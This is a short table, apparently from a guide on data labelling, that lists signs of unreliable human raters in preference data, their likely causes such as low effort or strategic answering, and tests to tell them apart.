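| Raters answer very quickly, fail check questions or follow position when the order changes | Low effort | Offer half the raters a bonus for hidden check questions and compare unpaid repeats |
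| Raters read carefully and pass the checks, but change their minds on close pairs | No settled view | Repeat the pairs with a prominent "can't tell" option and ask raters to explain their choices |
| Raters pass plain repeats but change their answers after rewording | No settled view, or two wordings that mean different things | Ask raters to explain both wordings, then test a clearer version |
| Raters move towards the expected majority once a bonus for agreement starts | Strategy, for money | Pay half the raters a flat fee and compare their answers |
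| Raters pass every test but always lean the same way on one topic | Strategy, for influence, or a sincere minority view | Ask how they read the question, then compare ratings that will train the model with ratings that will only measure it |
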